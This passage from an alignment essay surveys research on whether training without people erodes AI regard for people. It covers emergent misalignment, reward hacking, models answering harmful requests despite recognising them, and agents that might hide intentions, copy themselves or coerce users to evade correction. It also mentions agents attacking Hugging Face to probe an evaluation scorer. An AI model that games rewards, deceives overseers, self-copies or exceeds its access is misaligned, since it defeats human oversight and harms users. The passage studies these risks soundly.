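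A calculation with invented numbers shows how much starting from a model of human data could help. Suppose training favours goals with short descriptions, so a goal that takes n bits to specify has a starting weight of 2^−n. For a network without any concepts of people, "what people want" might take 1,000 bits and "what people click to approve" might take 200. The wrong goal would start with an advantage of 2^800 to 1, which no realistic amount of training could reverse. A pretrained network already has both concepts, so training only has to select one, which might take 20 bits for the right goal and 15 for the wrong one. The wrong goal's advantage would fall to 2^5, or 32 to 1, and a few training situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour could overturn it.

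One alignment researcher has pointed out that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including bad ones. Only the difference in difficulty between goals matters, and a better model need not reduce it. The difference shrank in this calculation because of the invented numbers. Training without people also contains no situations where the two goals would lead to different behaviour, so even a 5-bit difference would favour the wrong one.

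Others doubt that the natural abstractions hypothesis extends to values. An AI may well form a concept of electrons much like ours, because that concept helps any agent predict the same experiments. Concepts that depend on what an agent can do, or on what it finds easy, could differ much more. The hypothesis is therefore more likely to hold for diamonds than for concern for people.

### Knowing what people value and caring about it

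An agent can know what people value without caring about it. In 2023, after OpenAI's GPT-4 gave sensible answers to everyday moral questions, alignment researchers argued about what this showed. Matthew Barnett, who devised the lunar lander example, thought it should make researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more optimistic. He claimed that they had expected it to be hard to build an explicit function that people can query for the value of any outcome, which he distinguished from an AI that merely understands human values. He also claimed that GPT-4 came close to being such a function, with judgement approaching that of an average person, but not that it cared about human values.

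Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI replied that he had never expected a superintelligent AI to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values is a problem because designers have to get all of it into the AI's preferences, and getting it into the AI's predictions does not do that.

The way networks learn gives some support to this distinction. Training on human data corrects a network's false beliefs about people because they make its predictions worse. It wouldn't correct a lack of care for people, because a network that understood people perfectly could predict just as well without caring about them.

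Critics of Barnett's view also pointed out that a few lines of code could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and that nobody thinks this makes alignment easier. A defender replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model inside an agent shares the agent's knowledge and can follow its reasoning as it plans. This is a real advantage, but it helps only if the agent acts on the model's advice.

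Other participants questioned the distinction between predicting and preferring. One asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them, when nobody has identified what in its network would show the difference. Another thought that current models do care about people's preferences to some extent. On this view, it is uncertain whether much more powerful systems would still do so in new situations and under strong pressure to get results. Researchers can at least begin to test this by applying such pressure and seeing what changes.

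Barnett's function is of limited use for training an agent without people. The company could have a language model score everything the cart does in simulation, but because the simulation contains no people, a kind judge and a callous one would give the same scores. The function would help if the cart used it at work to evaluate each plan before carrying it out, as the lander's planning system did with its written reward.

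Knowledge of people can also make a wrong goal more dangerous. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) consider an agent that plans with a learned world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a learned reward model, which predicts the reward in each state. If the reward model has a systematic error, a better world model will make the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently. For example, a cart whose only goal is to make deliveries, and which can write well, might persuade the shift manager to remove a speed limit.

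Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that existing language models can recognise requests as harmful and still answer them. They tested models before and after extra training in reasoning, which used mostly maths or programming problems, none of it about harmful requests. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests. Afterwards, they did so for 60% to 95%. Yet the retrained models correctly labelled 95% to 99% of the same requests unsafe when asked to classify them.

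The extra training changed the models' behavior but left their knowledge in place, and that knowledge could still affect what they did. When Yong and Bach strengthened one model's internal signal for harmfulness partway through its reasoning, its answers became less harmful. Adding 50 examples of safe reasoning to that model's training data raised its refusal rate above 95%. If values attach easily to concepts a model already has, we would expect a few examples to be enough, though someone still had to supply them.

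### Maths, code and the method of training

Maths and programming exercises are nearly human-free environments. Developers usually train models on them with *verifiable rewards*, which are computed automatically, for instance by comparing an answer with the correct one or running a program's tests. Some word problems mention people, but the reward doesn't depend on how the model treats anyone.

The models that Yong and Bach tested might suggest that such exercises wear away a model's regard for people. But many of them had learned through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a network learns to reproduce worked solutions, instead of through rewards. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared the two methods, starting with a theoretical argument about rewards. Developers often add a penalty that grows as a model's answers move away from those of the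 original model:

objective = average reward − β × divergence from the original model

Cho and colleagues show that the policy with the highest value on this objective changes the probability of each way of answering according to how often it succeeds:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(success rate / β)

So if success is statistically independent of safety, training doesn't change the share of safe answers. For example, suppose a language model plans deliveries and is rewarded only for meeting a time limit, whether or not its plans are safe for workers. Before training, half of its plans meet the limit and 90% are safe. If e^(1/β) is 9, training raises the share that meet the limit from 50% to 90%. If plans that meet the limit are as safe as those that miss it, 90% of plans will still be safe after training. But if only 80% of plans that meet the limit are safe, and all plans that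 miss it are, the share of safe plans will fall to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 82%.

Cho and colleagues also derive a limit on how much safety can change when success and safety are connected. In this example, the limit would allow a change of 80 percentage points, so it gives little reassurance. The theory treats each prompt separately, and the penalty applies only to prompts used in training. Practice on maths could still change how a network responds to a request that never came up in training, because it uses the same weights for both.

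Experiments therefore matter more than the theorem here. On five sets of unsafe prompts, Cho and colleagues scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 4. Training with verifiable rewards changed the average score by −0.019, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Supervised fine-tuning raised it by 0.828. A second classifier counted harmful answers. Its results on the largest set, with 1,000 prompts, show what the averages conceal:

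| Original model | Further training | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | maths, verifiable reward (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | maths, verifiable reward (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | maths, verifiable reward | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | code, verifiable reward | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | maths, verifiable reward | 14.3% | 17.1% |
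| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | maths, verifiable reward | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The large improvements came from a maths model that gave many harmful answers to begin with. The "Instruct" models, which had already learned to follow instructions and refuse more often, all became slightly worse under verifiable rewards. The 32B model's increase of 5.8 percentage points is hard to attribute to chance, but it is much smaller than the increases from supervised fine-tuning, so the training method mattered more than the absence of people from the tasks. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two supervised models learned from different data.

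Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, ran a more even comparison. They trained four instruction-tuned models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on the same maths and programming datasets, using either reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards or supervised fine-tuning. They then measured 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusals, truthfulness, bias, willingness to accept correction and interest in gaining power, for a total of 60 combinations of model and behaviour.

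| | Verifiable reward | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the change | 1.53 points | 4.96 points |
| Combinations that clearly shifted | 3 | 18 |
| Combinations equivalent to the original | 47 | 32 |
| Undecided | 10 | 10 |

All three shifts under verifiable rewards occurred in one model, Llama 3.1 8B. It became better at refusing harmful requests with adversarial wording and endorsed stereotypes less, but made up more answers. Supervised fine-tuning produced improvements about as often as it did damage, so it mainly made behaviour less predictable. Each figure averages the maths and programming versions, so opposite changes in the two may have partly cancelled out.

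Elcock and colleagues reduced the drift by penalizing departures from the original model during supervised fine-tuning. In the two models they tested this way, the strongest penalty cut the average change from 4.68 points to 2.29. Such a penalty has roughly the same effect on a real network as holding c near −5 would have on the gem robot. It preserves whatever the network started with, including any bad behavior.

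Yong and Bach report a steep rise in harmful answers across a group of models that includes some trained only by reward, while Cho and colleagues and Elcock and colleagues found small effects in theirs. The studies used different models, amounts of training and tests. Refusing harmful requests is also only one part of how a system treats people. The results suggest that practice on tasks without people can leave a pretrained model's behaviour towards people mostly intact, but that this isn't guaranteed.

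### When training rewards cheating

A verifiable reward can be wrong even in a task with no people in it. A program written to recognise its tests instead of solving the problem still passes the automatic check. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning reward through a flaw in how the reward is calculated. It may affect a model quite differently from solving the same tasks honestly.

Much of the concern about this began with a related result from 2025, when Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make them misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. They trained the models to imitate examples of insecure code, without using any reward. Models they fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, which suggests that training on code was not enough to cause the effect.

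*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports a wider check of the same kind. For all but one of the harmful training sets, the researchers made a control set with the same prompts, subject and format but different answers. Across 104 model versions fine-tuned on control sets, the average change in their measure of misalignment was −0.023, which is close to zero. Ministral-3-14B reached 0.275 after fine-tuning on secure code, but no other control exceeded 0.090. Part of the effect in that model may therefore come from fine-tuning on code in general. In the others, the harm came from the content of the answers.

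Emergent misalignment may also be easier to avoid than it first seemed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that it emerges late in fine-tuning, after models have nearly mastered the narrow task. Stopping early prevented it and kept an average of 93% of task performance. When models were trained on medical data, stopping early prevented the training from similarly generalizing to untruthful answers in only 67% of cases.

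Rewarded cheating can have similar effects. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that reward hacking in the kind of environments used to train production models had led to broader misalignment. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a narrower spread. Models that learned to cheat in a number game under verifiable rewards also cheated on two collections of programming problems, though less on the harder collection, where it is also more difficult to cheat successfully.

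Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) got a different result in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, in programming environments that all rewarded cheating. They then tested it on problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that only a cheating program could pass. Training raised the share of these problems on which the model cheated from 3% to 38%, but severe misbehaviour outside programming stayed near zero. The model became only slightly worse on a test of harmful actions by AI agents.

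Khursheed and colleagues also trained versions of the model to follow a written constitution, which included rules about being honest and against gaming evaluations. These versions still learned to cheat on programming tasks, though they cheated about half as often as the ordinary model on short writing tasks, which looked nothing like the training environments. Devoting about a quarter of each training step to questions about the constitution did not reduce cheating on the programming tests. The models were rewarded for respecting the rule against gaming evaluations in conversation and for breaking it in code, and they could learn to do both. This is a problem for any plan to offset training without humans by adding separate lessons about people.

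Some changes did not depend on rewarded cheating. In one version, lying increased after both the hacking environments and ordinary bug-fixing tasks that nobody had deliberately made hackable. The models had also learned from the constitution to favour American companies and certain cheeses. Later reward training often eroded the preference for American companies, even when the reward did not oppose it, while the preference for the cheeses mostly survived. A preference can therefore fade even when nothing in training contradicts it, as c does under weight decay. It was not obvious beforehand which of the two preferences would fade.

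Pretraining may help explain why agents that learn to cheat sometimes behave badly in other ways. In human writing, people who cheat often do other bad things too, so a pretrained network that learns to cheat may also pick up behaviour that usually accompanies cheating. An agent with random starting weights would have no such associations. If this explanation is right, what a pretrained agent learns in environments without people can affect how it treats people, for better or worse.

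The problem also occurs outside experiments. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face seemed to have done so mainly to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

### Learning mainly from experience

Pretraining answers Steiner's argument only for agents whose behaviour comes largely from human data. But David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from experience rather than from human data.

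Silver and Sutton propose taking rewards from measurable signals in the world, such as exam results, profits, energy use or a person's heart rate. A neural network would select and combine these signals to suit the user's goal. If someone asked to get fitter, the reward could depend on their heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. Users would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward accordingly. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human data could then guide a large amount of independent learning.

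Such agents' users would be part of the training environment and would affect the reward, so the argument's second premise would be false for much of their training. But the agents would lack the regard for people that a language model picks up from human writing. Anything they learned about treating people would have to come from the reward, as with an agent that starts from random weights.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way but expects the plan for rewards to fail. An agent rewarded for recorded steps could earn more reward by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise and preventing them from switching it off. Feedback from users and developers can correct such behaviour at first, but Byrnes argues that this stops working once an agent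 can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding its intentions. Feedback would also come too late if the agent's own estimates favoured copying itself to another computer, because it would receive the low reward only after making the copy.

His explanation of why language models are a misleading guide bears most directly on Steiner's argument. In pretraining, a network that observes a person's next word learns to produce that word in the same context. It needs no reward to turn what it observes into behaviour, so it inherits human habits, including kind ones. An agent that learns from experience doesn't copy people in this way. If it sees a man queue for ice cream, it learns that queueing gets people ice cream, but it has no reason to queue unless it wants ice cream, or to care whether the man gets any.

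The cart could therefore work among people for years and learn a lot about them without coming to value their welfare. Byrnes's objection goes further than Steiner's because adding people to the environment doesn't remove it. To remove it, the reward would have to depend on how the agent treats people, and the agent would have to be unable to earn it just as well by pretending.

The evidence doesn't support Byrnes's near certainty that a powerful agent of this type would only pretend to be kind unless someone invents new techniques. In XLand, agents that learned without human data became less inclined to get in each other's way, even in a test where stepping aside brought no extra reward on average. They weren't powerful agents dealing with people, but their behavior shows that something other than indifference can develop without human data. However, their designers hadn't planned this behavior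 and could not have relied on it.

Byrnes sees a possible solution. Most people care about others partly because of innate social drives, which he regards as part of the brain's reward function. If researchers understood how these drives work, they could try to give an agent a reward that makes kindness worthwhile for its own sake. Byrnes is working on this problem and says that nobody yet knows how the drives work.
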